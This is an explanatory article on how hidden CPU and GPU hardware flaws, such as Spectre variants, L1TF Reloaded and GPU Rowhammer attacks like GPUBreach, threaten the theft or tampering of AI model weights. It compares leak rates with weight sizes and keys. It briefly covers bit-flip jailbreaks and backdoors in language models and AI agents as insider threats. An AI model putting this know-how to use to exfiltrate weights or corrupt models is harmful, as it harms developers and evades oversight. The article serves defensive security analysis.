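# What hidden hardware vulnerabilities mean for the security of AI model weights

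## Where do model weights sit in a data centre, and what separates them from other users?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. This makes the weights the most valuable thing a thief could take from a company that builds frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

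Software provides most of the separation between model weights and other users. It sets which program may read which part of a computer's memory, and it relies on processors, memory chips and GPUs (the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI) to enforce those rules exactly. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in chips, some of them years after the chips went on sale, that let one program read or corrupt another's data even though the software had no bug. A latent hardware vulnerability is a flaw of this kind that is present in chips already in use but has not been publicly discovered. An intelligence service could know of such a flaw and keep it secret.

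The US research institute RAND (2024), whose report on securing weights has become the standard reference, counts every parameter a model learns in training as a weight. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once the weights exist, generating a thousand tokens (fragments of words) costs less than half a cent. Both models are now old, but theft is still attractive because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

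The size of a model follows from simple arithmetic. Take a trillion parameters and store each in one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

Real files are close to this size. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, takes up 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, 2025). Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), because it uses 4-bit weights (hfviewer, *Kimi K3, previewed*, 2026). At half a byte each, the weights come to 1.4 terabytes, and the remainder is presumably scaling factors and some parts kept at higher precision. Closed models seem to fall in the same range. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) puts the largest at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

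### From storage to the GPU

A stored model is a set of ordinary files, which a lab can encrypt. But to produce an answer, the hardware has to multiply the user's input by the weights, and it needs the actual numbers to do that. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI services. So the weights have to appear in plaintext (unencrypted) at some point on the way from disk to GPU.

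In an ordinary deployment, the server decrypts the weight files into the host's main memory, which is attached to its central processor (CPU), and then copies the weights over a link called PCIe into the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights in such a deployment as plaintext both in host memory and on the link. The server copies them once, when the service starts. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), they then stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs; the GPU reads them every time it processes a request and never changes them. The accelerators used for frontier models have a kind of memory called HBM, while workstation cards and some server cards have GDDR, and published attacks do not affect the two equally.

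One GPU cannot hold a frontier model. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on NVIDIA's B200, so Kimi K3 would need at least nine B200s for its weights alone, plus memory for users' conversations. Operators therefore split the weights across many GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

Confidential computing, which combines hardware encryption and access control to protect a running program even from the server's operator, delays the decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design:

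1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a key management service.
2. The server starts a protected environment, and its hardware signs a report stating which software is running inside. This report is an attestation.
3. The key service checks the report. If the software is the approved version, the service sends the key, itself encrypted so that only the protected environment can open it.
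4. The protected environment decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the trip across PCIe, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

The reference design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* follows the same order, and the host handles only ciphertext. In a stricter variant, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the CPU just passes encrypted data along. OpenAI has proposed a similar design in which weights stay encrypted until they load onto the accelerator, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

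With or without confidential computing, a complete plaintext copy of the model very likely sits in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service, and its secrecy depends on access control. Jain and colleagues write that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the weights as plaintext and that the hardware only controls who may read it, because encrypting every memory access would slow the GPU too much. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe unencrypted data in the accelerator's private memory. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in GPU memory, but their own list of what the system encrypts includes only the PCIe copies, the command channel and the NVLink traffic.

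### The boundaries that keep others out

The most basic boundary separates processes, which are running programs. A process uses virtual addresses instead of physical ones, and the processor looks each one up in a page table, which lists the physical memory the process may reach. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, writes these tables. If a process's table has no entry leading to another process's data, the processor blocks any attempt to access that data.

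A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system and network. Cloud operators like containers because they start quickly and waste few resources. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and only that kernel's page tables keep their memory separate, so one serious kernel bug exposes them all.

Virtual machines separate users further by giving each one its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, maintains a second layer of page tables that the virtual machines cannot edit. (A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine, often used to sandbox a single task or AI agent.) How much two virtual machines still share depends on the cloud. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, assigns physical cores and memory to one customer's machine at a time and shares no memory pages between customers. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing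 side-channels* states that customers share a core and its innermost cache, a small store of recently used data, only on cheaper "burstable" machines. Customers may also share the larger L3 cache, depending on the processor and the size of machine they rent. AWS justifies this policy by pointing out that most side-channel attacks to date relied on shared cores. That reasoning is sensible, but known attacks are weak evidence about a flaw nobody has found yet.

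GPUs have their own version of these boundaries. Each process that uses an NVIDIA GPU gets a context with its own virtual addresses and page tables (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *GPUBreach*). The GPU driver, which runs in the host's kernel, writes those tables to the GPU's memory. Several processes can share one GPU by taking turns, or run at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature separates them more strongly by partitioning the chip. Each partition has its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so neighbours share much less hardware.

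A GPU can also read and write the host's main memory directly, bypassing the CPU's page tables. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Without it, anyone who took over a GPU could then reach the rest of the server.

All of these boundaries depend on a trustworthy kernel or hypervisor. Confidential computing does not require that trust. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, Intel's processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and NVIDIA's GPU is part of the same protected zone. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists side channels and physical attacks among the threats the design does not protect against.

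### How hardware can fail correct software

At each of these boundaries, software sets a rule, such as a page-table entry, and a circuit enforces it billions of times a second. Programmers can get the software exactly right. AWS (2026) launched a formally verified isolation engine for its virtual machines, meaning there is a mathematical proof that the isolation code meets its specification. But a proof about code relies on a description of the processor, and if the chip departs from that description, data can escape even though the proof is still valid.

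Chips behave differently from their descriptions for two reasons. First, the manual specifies the result of each instruction but lets the manufacturer decide most of the microarchitecture, the internal design that carries out those instructions. This design includes caches and predictors whose contents depend on what other programs did a moment earlier. Second, memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and heavy activity in neighbouring cells can drain that charge.

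The first of these reasons gives rise to side channels, which are physical or timing effects from which a program can infer data it is not allowed to read. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the report on weights, gives an old example in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). RSA encryption works by multiplying and squaring numbers. The two operations draw different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the power use can work out the secret key within minutes, even though the encryption itself has no mistake in it. Nevo considers shared cloud servers especially exposed, because customers on the same machine can often observe one another's use of its resources.

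A covert channel is a side channel that two cooperating programs use to exchange data. One program deliberately varies the load on a shared component, and the other measures the effect. Covert channels matter for containment because a program that already has a secret can use one to pass it out of a sandbox that forbids communication. In other side-channel attacks, the attacker extracts the secret from a victim that isn't cooperating.

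Hardware flaws also differ in what they do to data:

- Some leak it. The attacker learns the contents of memory that a boundary should have hidden, and the contents stay as they were. Flaws in speculative execution, a processor's practice of running instructions before it knows that they are needed, belong here.
- Some corrupt it. In Rowhammer, rapid, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in the rows beside it, so the attacker changes data without having permission to write it.
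- Some leave it behind. A chip hands memory or registers from one user to the next without clearing them, and the next user finds what remains.

These categories can overlap. An attacker who corrupts bits in a page table may also gain the ability to read memory, as Lin and colleagues did on a GPU.

### Theft, tampering and four kinds of attacker

Theft means copying the weights, while tampering means changing them, or the code that uses them, so that the model performs badly or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. RAND's report covers only theft, treating model integrity as important but out of scope, and much of the later discussion has also focused on theft. Thiergart, in the talk *Security* (2025), argued that sabotage deserves more attention because once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, rival states would have a growing reason to damage one another's models, perhaps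 so gradually that nobody notices.

Hardware flaws affect theft and sabotage differently. A thief has to move roughly a terabyte, which RAND counts as an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice and stop. A thief can get around this by obtaining the key that decrypts the stored files, which is typically only about 32 bytes long, and then needs only a copy of the encrypted files. A saboteur can do harm by changing a few bits. But sabotage is easier to undo, because a lab that detects tampering can reload the model from a clean copy, while it cannot recall stolen weights.

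Who could exploit a flaw depends on where they start. Four starting points cover most of the published work:

- A co-tenant is another user whose code runs on the same physical machine or GPU. The hypervisor, the GPU context or the partition stands in the way. A lab that rents whole servers has no co-tenants on them, but Jain and colleagues point out that customers of a cloud still share network segments and racks, and in some configurations the links between GPUs.
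- Untrusted code inside the lab's own systems may arrive in a compromised software package or come from an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Renting whole servers does nothing against it. Thiergart urges labs to treat their own models as a new type of insider threat, and Nevo adds that machine-learning software has sprawling dependencies and that GPU firmware, the software built into the chip, usually goes unaudited.
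- The server's operator controls the host and the hypervisor. Without confidential computing this party can read anything in host memory, as Cohere, in its *Security Model*, acknowledges about the providers of its own infrastructure. An intruder who has taken over the operator's systems has the same power.
- Someone with physical access can attach instruments to the machine, for example a device that records traffic on the PCIe link. Page tables and hypervisors are no obstacle to a probe on a wire. Encryption of the link is, which leaves the plaintext in GPU memory as the remaining target.

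Labs often face the last two. Jain and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all serve models from data centres whose hardware they do not physically control, and that the copies of the weights used to serve users are spread over many more sites than the training clusters.

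## How much can speculative-execution flaws in CPUs leak?

The longest public record of hardware leaks concerns speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Programs contain many branches, points at which the next instruction depends on some value. If that value has to come from main memory, the processor could run hundreds of instructions while it waits. So it predicts the likely path from how earlier branches turned out and starts running the instructions on it. This saves time if the prediction is correct. If not, the processor discards the results and goes back to the branch.

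### How discarded work leaves a trace

Discarding the results restores main memory and the registers (the processor's working storage) to what they would have been if the wrong path had never run. It does not restore the cache. Gordon (2026) explains in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* that traces of the discarded work linger. Whatever the discarded instructions fetched may still be in the cache, and a program can detect this because cached data loads faster than other data.

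A kernel might keep a list of ten items and return item n to any program that requests it, after checking that n is no more than ten. If a program requests valid items many times, the predictor starts to predict that the check will succeed. The program then requests item 5,000. While the check is waiting for its data, the processor fetches whatever is stored where item 5,000 would be, which may be part of somebody's password. If the next instruction uses the fetched value to choose another location to load, the contents of that location go into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards its results and the program gets an error message. But the cached location now loads faster than the others, which lets the program work out the value it was not allowed to see.

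The kernel's check worked correctly. One round of the attack reveals a few bits at most, and other activity on the machine disturbs the timing, so an attacker has to repeat the measurement many times. The recent attacks in this section therefore leak a few bytes or a few dozen bytes per second, while the machines' memory transfers gigabytes per second.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the cost of a real fix

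Researchers disclosed the first two flaws of this class, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018. The kernel with the ten-item list is an example of Spectre, in which the attacker steers a prediction. Meltdown needs no misprediction. On affected chips, a program could request kernel data it had no permission to read, and the chip passed the data to the next instructions before it handled the permission error. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, writes that the techniques behind these attacks were not new, but that combining them did more damage than people had thought possible.

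Randal also writes that Meltdown-type flaws have proven tractable, while Spectre-type flaws have been much harder to fix. Designers can repair Meltdown in one place, by making the chip withhold data until it has checked the permission. Spectre can't be repaired in one place because the leak comes from the way the predictor, the cache and the program's own check interact, even though each works as intended. To remove the leak completely, chipmakers would have to give up prediction or hide every trace of it, and either would make chips much slower.

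Vendors have mostly patched particular attacks. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, calls these patches "spot" mitigations, which make a flaw too hard to exploit with known techniques but leave its cause in the chip.

Spot mitigations tend not to last, as the history of Spectre v2 shows. This variant misleads the processor about the address it should jump to next. Trujillo and Yan trace the sequence of defences and attacks in *TONTOU*. Software makers first rewrote the vulnerable jumps as returns, the instructions that end a subroutine, because a different predictor handles those. The Retbleed attack then exploited returns as well, on both Intel and AMD chips. AMD responded by routing the kernel's returns through one central return and cleaning the predictor for it each time a program enters the kernel. Another attack, Inception, broke that defence. AMD's next defence, saferet,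 cleans the predictor immediately before every return.

Intel relied more on hardware. Its newer chips keep predictions learned in user programs away from the kernel. Branch History Injection got around this isolation through the processor's record of recent branches, so Intel recommended clearing or isolating that record too. Then VUSec's *Training Solo* showed that even perfect isolation between programs and kernel is not enough, because an attacker can induce the kernel to mistrain its own predictions. (VUSec is a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.)

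Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, two of whom work at AMD, describe the existing fixes for Spectre v2 as often ad hoc and specific to one attack and one chip design. They propose restricting which secrets speculative code can reach, since every attack of this kind needs to reach one. That seems the better approach to undiscovered flaws, because it does not depend on knowing how an attacker will mislead the branch predictor.

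### From an ordinary program into the kernel

Trujillo and Yan's own attack, published in August 2026, exploits a gap common to all the cleaning defences. The kernel or the processor cleans the predictor before using it, and the defences rely on nothing hostile happening in between. With saferet the gap is only two instructions, or tens of nanoseconds by Gordon's account. But processors constantly pause for interrupts, short routines that serve a timer or a network card, and these can occur almost anywhere. Linux also lets ordinary programs set timers. If an interrupt falls inside the gap, the processor runs other kernel code, which an attacker can use to contaminate the predictor again.

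Trujillo and Yan tested four processors. They caused mispredictions in kernel code on two Intel chips (Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake) and on AMD's Zen 2. Antipov (2026) reports in *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров* that the main variant of the attack produced none on AMD's Zen 4. Trujillo and Yan built a complete exploit only on Zen 2. A program without special privileges, using all eight of the machine's cores, read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% of the bytes correct. Locating the kernel's memory took about nine minutes and succeeded in all ten attempts. The program then searched for the file that contains the root password hash (a scrambled form of the administrator's password) and found it in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average.

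The result is limited because the attacker must already be running code on the machine, half the searches failed, and on Intel the researchers showed that they could steer predictions but not that they could steal data. The vendors disagreed about how much the attack matters. AMD said it would patch the Linux kernel. Intel paid a bug bounty bonus but considers no new fix necessary, saying that practical exploitability "depends on many factors" and that its existing guidance covers the attack. Trujillo and Yan object that Intel's guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the attack. Arm, whose designs also clean predictors, replied that it does not actively protect against this category of leakage.

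The obvious repair is to clean the predictor again when the interrupt ends. This looks workable on AMD. On older Intel chips it could make things worse, because the attack depends on the interrupt leaving the predictor in a consistent state, and cleaning it does that. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should help. Trujillo and Yan don't report measurements of how much these repairs would slow the system. They say that fully flushing the predictor on every entry to the kernel, a more thorough alternative for AMD, would slow it heavily, and that blocking interrupts for as long as the kernel runs would make it too unresponsive.

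A month later, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) described a leak in just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. These compilers reuse memory, writing new code where they have deleted old code. The processor runs the new code correctly, but its predictor may still hold a jump target that it learned from the old code. The processor then briefly runs the new code from an unintended starting point, which can skip a safety check. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that processors from all three companies are affected.

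VUSec examined three such compilers and built two working exploits against the one in the Linux kernel. On a modern Intel processor with its protections switched on, a local program read arbitrary memory at 8 bytes per second and recovered the root password hash, which takes three to five minutes according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026). In Firefox, where a malicious web page would attack another open tab, the group estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second but did not build a complete attack. In GraalVM, an Oracle product that can run untrusted scripts in a sandbox, the compiler's housekeeping wiped the outdated predictions before the researchers could use them. VUSec does not think this obstacle is fundamental.

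The chipmakers replied that processors already have a way to flush old predictions and that software should use it. Linux now flushes them on all cores whenever its compiler reuses memory that earlier code has run from. It also tries to avoid such reuse, which suggests that flushing slows the system noticeably, though VUSec's account gives no figure for the slowdown. Oracle has also deployed a fix.

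Both attacks let a local program with few privileges read kernel memory, and neither needs a second customer on the machine. They therefore matter even to a lab that rents or owns whole servers, because a compromised software package already runs as a local program.

### From one virtual machine to another

Clouds rely on hypervisors to contain exactly this sort of program. Two results from 2025 tested that boundary.

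VMScape, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, lets someone who controls a virtual machine read memory belonging to the host. On Linux, part of the hypervisor runs in the kernel, and another part is an ordinary program, often QEMU, which imitates disks and network cards for the virtual machine. Chipmakers had extended the isolation of the predictor to virtual machines. This covered the most obvious case, but the researchers found that a virtual machine could still influence predictions in QEMU. According to SC Media, the attack works on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's Coffee Lake, and leaks QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second with 98.7% accuracy, though it succeeded in only 43% of attempts. It could expose a disk encryption key within 128 seconds. At that rate, the attack would read only about 4 kilobytes in 128 seconds, so the figure presumably leaves out most of the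 search for the key. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the whole attack at about 18 minutes.

Linux now fixes this by flushing the predictor each time a virtual machine hands control to the hypervisor, before QEMU runs again. Linux Adictos puts the typical performance overhead at about 1%. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing mitigations on its processors address the problem and that its engineers helped Linux apply them.

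L1TF Reloaded should worry cloud customers more, because Hertogh and colleagues carried it out on commercial clouds. L1TF is a 2018 flaw in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. It lets a virtual machine speculatively read any data in the innermost cache of the core it runs on, no matter whose data it is. On these older chips, an operator can stop the leak completely only by switching off the hypervisor's layer of page tables, which cloud providers avoided because it slows virtual machines too much. Instead, they emptied the cache at certain moments before a virtual machine resumed and kept customers who do not trust each other off the same core. These measures left the flaw in place but kept other customers' data out of the cache.

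Hertogh and colleagues got the data back into the cache. A very common code pattern in the hypervisor, harmless by itself, can speculatively load memory it should not touch, and the old flaw then exposes that memory. With permission from Google and Amazon, the researchers rented machines from both companies' production fleets through ordinary customer accounts. They had no inside information and attacked only their own virtual machines. On Google's cloud, one virtual machine read the private key of a web server in another, which an attacker can use to impersonate the server.

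The attack read about 1 byte per second, and on Google's machines half the bytes were wrong because of an undisclosed Google defence. It still recovered the complete key in 25 of 28 runs, after 14.2 hours on average. Run times varied widely because the first step alone could take half an hour or three days. When the researchers loaded the machine with heavy memory, disk and network traffic, all ten runs succeeded and the average rose only to 15.2 hours. Neither cloud's monitoring detected anything in several months of experiments, even though Google had been running a system since 2018 to watch for certain L1TF attacks.

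On Amazon's cloud, the same attack read some of the hypervisor's own data but nothing from other virtual machines. Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space, so speculative code in the hypervisor cannot reach it. Google introduced a similar separation on its vulnerable processors after learning of the attack, and both companies installed a Linux patch for the code the researchers had used. Hertogh and colleagues describe removing memory from the hypervisor's address space as a low-overhead measure but give no percentage. They doubt that anyone can find every instance of the risky code pattern. Google searched for such code in 2020 and missed the instance they exploited.

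The affected processors are old but still in use. According to Hertogh and colleagues, four of Amazon's ten general-purpose machine types with Intel processors may run on them, and four of Google's twenty may too. A lab's newest GPU servers are unlikely to contain one, but the lab also has web servers, build machines and login systems, which may well run on cheaper, older hardware and hold credentials for the lab's other machines.

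Newer chips also leak data. In 2025 AMD disclosed a family of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks, which Hertogh and colleagues group with L1TF because they too let software read data from the core it runs on. In November 2026 the family grew to three flaws and expanded to include AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had earlier said that two of the three did not affect Zen 5. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that on Turin, the server version of Zen 5, an attacker with code on the same core may be able to infer data from other processes or from the kernel. Attacks could also have crossed from one virtual machine to another or to the host, but Google had already closed those routes on its own servers.

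There is less public evidence on these flaws than on the other attacks. The Hacker News mentions no leak rate and no extracted secrets, AMD rates the attacks as highly complex, and neither AMD nor Google reports any exploitation. To fix the flaws, Google's customers need to update their operating system and then stop and start their virtual machines, because a reboot is not enough. Companies with their own Turin servers need new firmware as well. AMD warns that the mitigation may slow some workloads but does not say by how much.

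### A terabyte or 32 bytes

The time needed to copy something through a leak is its size divided by the leak rate. At 1 kilobyte per second, a terabyte of model weights takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10³ bytes per second = 10⁹ seconds ≈ 32 years

while a 32-byte encryption key takes 0.03 seconds. Most of the published rates are much lower than that:

| Attack | Bytes per second | 1 terabyte of weights | 32-byte key |
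|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,000 | 32 years | 0.03 seconds |
| VMScape | 32 | 990 years | 1 second |
| Branch Target Reuse (Linux) | 8 | 4,000 years | 4 seconds |
| Trujillo and Yan (Zen 2) | 5.47 | 5,800 years | 6 seconds |
| L1TF Reloaded | 1 | 32,000 years | 32 seconds |

Real attacks take longer than these times because the attacker has to search for the data and misreads some bytes. In the L1TF Reloaded runs on Google's cloud, preparation and searching took about 97% of the 14.2 hours, and reading the key took 0.4 hours. Even that is several times longer than the nominal rate implies for a 256-byte key, presumably because so many bytes were misread the first time. Stealing a key therefore realistically takes minutes to days, nearly all of it spent finding the key.

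For weights, the volume of data matters far more than the search. A month of uninterrupted leaking at VMScape's rate would yield about 83 megabytes, less than 0.01% of a terabyte. An attacker could divide the work among many servers that hold the same model. Using a thousand servers would cut VMScape's 990 years to about one, but the attacker would have to get into every server and keep the leak going for the whole year. At 98.7% accuracy, the stolen terabyte would also contain 13 billion wrong bytes, which the attacker could not easily identify. Keys are simple to check. Hertogh and colleagues tested whether the numbers they had read were prime, as the parts of an RSA key must be, because a misread number almost never is.

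All the attacks in this section read memory that the CPU can reach. An attacker using a slow leak would have to read the weights while they are in that memory on their way to the GPU, and that copy may not last long.

The argument from speed has one real weakness, which is that it relies on recently published flaws. Leaks through the cache are not limited in principle to 32 bytes per second. Meltdown leaked hundreds of kilobytes per second on unpatched chips, and at about 400 kilobytes per second, copying a terabyte takes a month. An attacker who had kept a similar flaw secret might therefore be able to copy weights in bulk from host memory. The defender would then depend on the weights not staying in memory for long and on someone noticing a terabyte leaving the network.

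Size does not protect keys and credentials, which are small enough for even the slowest leak to expose. Researchers have stolen a disk encryption key, a web server's private key and, twice, a root password hash. A login token joined the list in August 2026. Jungco (2026), in *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT*, reports that researchers used Spectre remotely to leak the token from one program to another on Cloudflare's Workers service, which runs many customers' code side by side. The researchers wrote that Cloudflare's isolation had been insufficient in production. The Hacker News adds that they accessed no customer data and that Cloudflare, which has since strengthened the isolation, found no sign of real attacks in the previous three years.

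Researchers target small secrets partly because they make convincing demonstrations, so the list does not prove that real thieves would do the same. But a thief after model weights has good reason to target a decryption key or storage credential, which can give access to the complete model at network speed. A password hash is less useful because the thief still has to guess the password.

This is consistent with RAND's view that the size of the weights favours the defender, and with Nevo's power-use example, in which the side channel yields a key rather than a large body of data. Nevo's concern about shared cloud servers looks well founded after L1TF Reloaded. But an attacker who steals a key still has to get the weights out while the key works, and a credential that expires after an hour is of little use if it takes 14 hours to find.

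## What can Rowhammer do to weights in GPU memory?

Rowhammer flips bits in memory, so it changes data, while the processor flaws described so far only leak it slowly. On GPUs, attackers can also use Rowhammer to read data quickly. The page tables that keep one program's GPU memory separate from another's are stored in the same chips as the model weights, so flipping one bit in the right place can give an attacker access to all of the GPU's memory.

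### Why dense memory disturbs itself

CPUs and GPUs keep most of their working data in DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read or write anything in a row, the chip has to activate the entire row, and each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows lose a little charge. This normally does no harm, because DRAM cells leak anyway and the memory compensates by refreshing every row on a schedule, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. But a program that activates one row many thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell enough to flip its bit.

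Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs, demonstrated this on Intel and AMD computers with a program that corrupted data by reading from nearby addresses. They blamed miniaturisation, because cells that are smaller and closer together are harder to stop from interacting electrically. Later measurements support this explanation. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, cite a minimum of about 139,000 activations to cause a first bit flip in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power version for phones and laptops.

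Page tables offer no protection against Rowhammer, because the attacker's program never accesses the victim's row. It reads only its own rows, which it is allowed to do, and those reads flip bits in the victim's row nearby. On CPUs, attackers have used such flips to weaken cryptographic keys, corrupt the program that grants administrator rights and rewrite page tables.

Memory makers responded with targeted refresh, in which the chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can overload it. Hu and colleagues note that one such attack, TRRespass, caused bit flips again on roughly 30% of DDR4 modules.

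The other defence is ECC, an error-correcting code. The memory stores some extra check bits with the data (on the NVIDIA cards discussed below, apparently one byte for every 16) and compares the two whenever a program reads. What happens next depends on how many bits in the group have flipped:

- With one flip, the check bits show which bit is wrong, and the hardware corrects it.
- With two, the hardware can tell that the data is wrong but not how to repair it, so it reports an error.
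- Three can look exactly like a single flip somewhere else. The hardware then "corrects" a healthy bit, reports success and passes on data with four wrong bits.

ECC was designed for occasional random faults, which seldom hit the same 16 bytes twice. An attacker who can cause many flips makes such repeated hits more likely. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, mounted Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory, so the host memory that weights pass through on their way to a GPU is not immune either.

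### One flipped bit in a model

For a decade, nearly all of this work concerned memory attached to CPUs. GPU memory looked like a harder target because it takes about four times as long to answer a request, which leaves less time for hammering between refreshes. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame this by running many GPU threads at once. They tested an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 that many cloud providers also rent out, with ECC off. After hammering four banks for 30 hours each, they found eight bit flips. They found none on an A100 (a server GPU with HBM) or a laptop RTX 3080.

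Eight flips are very few in 48 gigabytes, but one was enough to ruin a model. The researchers attacked five well-known image classifiers whose weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. Such a number has a sign, a five-bit exponent *e* and a ten-bit fraction *m*, and ordinarily stands for

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, and it is 0 in any weight smaller than 2. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, which dominates the calculations that follow. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.1%.

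The measurements match this pattern. Of the four flips tried, two landed on the top exponent bit, and each cut the accuracy of all five models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as guessing randomly among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two landed in the fraction and made almost no difference. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour in all, but on average eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy.

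The attack depended on the attacker and victim taking turns on the same card, and on their software managing memory in a way that let the attacker influence where the model was stored. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the eight flips fell on the corresponding bit. Newer low-precision formats should also limit the damage, since a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values and no single flip can make it 65,536 times larger. However, GPUHammer did not test a model with 4-bit weights.

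This is also rather crude sabotage, because an operator would quickly notice a model whose answers had become no better than chance, and could reload it. A more worrying kind of tampering leaves the model working but changes how it behaves. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most 25 well-chosen bit flips can jailbreak a large language model, making it comply with requests it was trained to refuse. For comparison, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. Other researchers have used flips to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted one with a single flip.

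An attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, because that depends on tiny variations in how the chip was made. With eight weak cells known on a whole card, changing 25 specific bits of a language model would be very hard. Weights also don't change while a model is in service, so an operator can easily detect even one altered bit by periodically computing a checksum of the weights and comparing it with the original. However, few operators seem likely to do this routinely for a terabyte of weights.

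### Flips in the page tables

GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, three more attacks on GDDR6 cards, became public in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). All three target the GPU's page tables instead of the model. A page-table entry holds a physical address, and a flip in that address makes the entry point to a different place in memory. If it points to another page table, the attacker's program can edit that table's entries as though they were its own data, and give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory without further flips.

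For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues again used an A6000 with ECC off. They hammered six banks for three hours each and found 34 bit flips, nine of them in usable positions. This search is slow, but the attacker can do it ahead of time. The takeover took 17 seconds on average and worked both when programs took turns on the card and when they shared it through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service.

They then copied language-model weights out of another program's memory. The victims were inference servers running models from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) with about seven billion parameters each. Copying one complete model, about 16 gigabytes, took a minute and a half. Another 15 minutes of statistical comparison showed which family the model came from, even for versions that other developers had fine-tuned. The researchers left rebuilding a working model from the copied data to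 future work. But the weights of an open model are numbers in a known arrangement, so rebuilding one seems feasible with enough effort.

The speed undermines the reassuring arithmetic of the CPU attacks:

16 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 90 seconds ≈ 180 megabytes per second

At this rate a terabyte takes about an hour and a half, compared with 990 years for VMScape, so the size of the weights no longer helps the defender inside the machine. It still helps a defender who watches the network, because an attacker would have to take over each GPU that holds part of a frontier model and then get the data out of the building.

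An attacker with this access can write to memory as easily as read it, and so no longer depends on where the weak cells are. Lin and colleagues list model weights among the data that such an attacker could alter, but they demonstrated an attack that is harder to detect. Most AI software multiplies matrices with routines from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. By changing one instruction in the copy of cuBLAS in GPU memory, they reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while running time changed by less than 7%. A checksum of the weights would find nothing wrong, because the weights are intact, and users cannot normally inspect the code in GPU memory. An operator would certainly notice the drop in accuracy, but might spend a long time looking for the cause in the wrong place.

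Secrets that stay in memory only briefly were harder to steal. The researchers also tried to steal private keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library that keeps each key in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and they recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Model weights stay in memory much longer, so an attacker who wants them doesn't face the same time limit.

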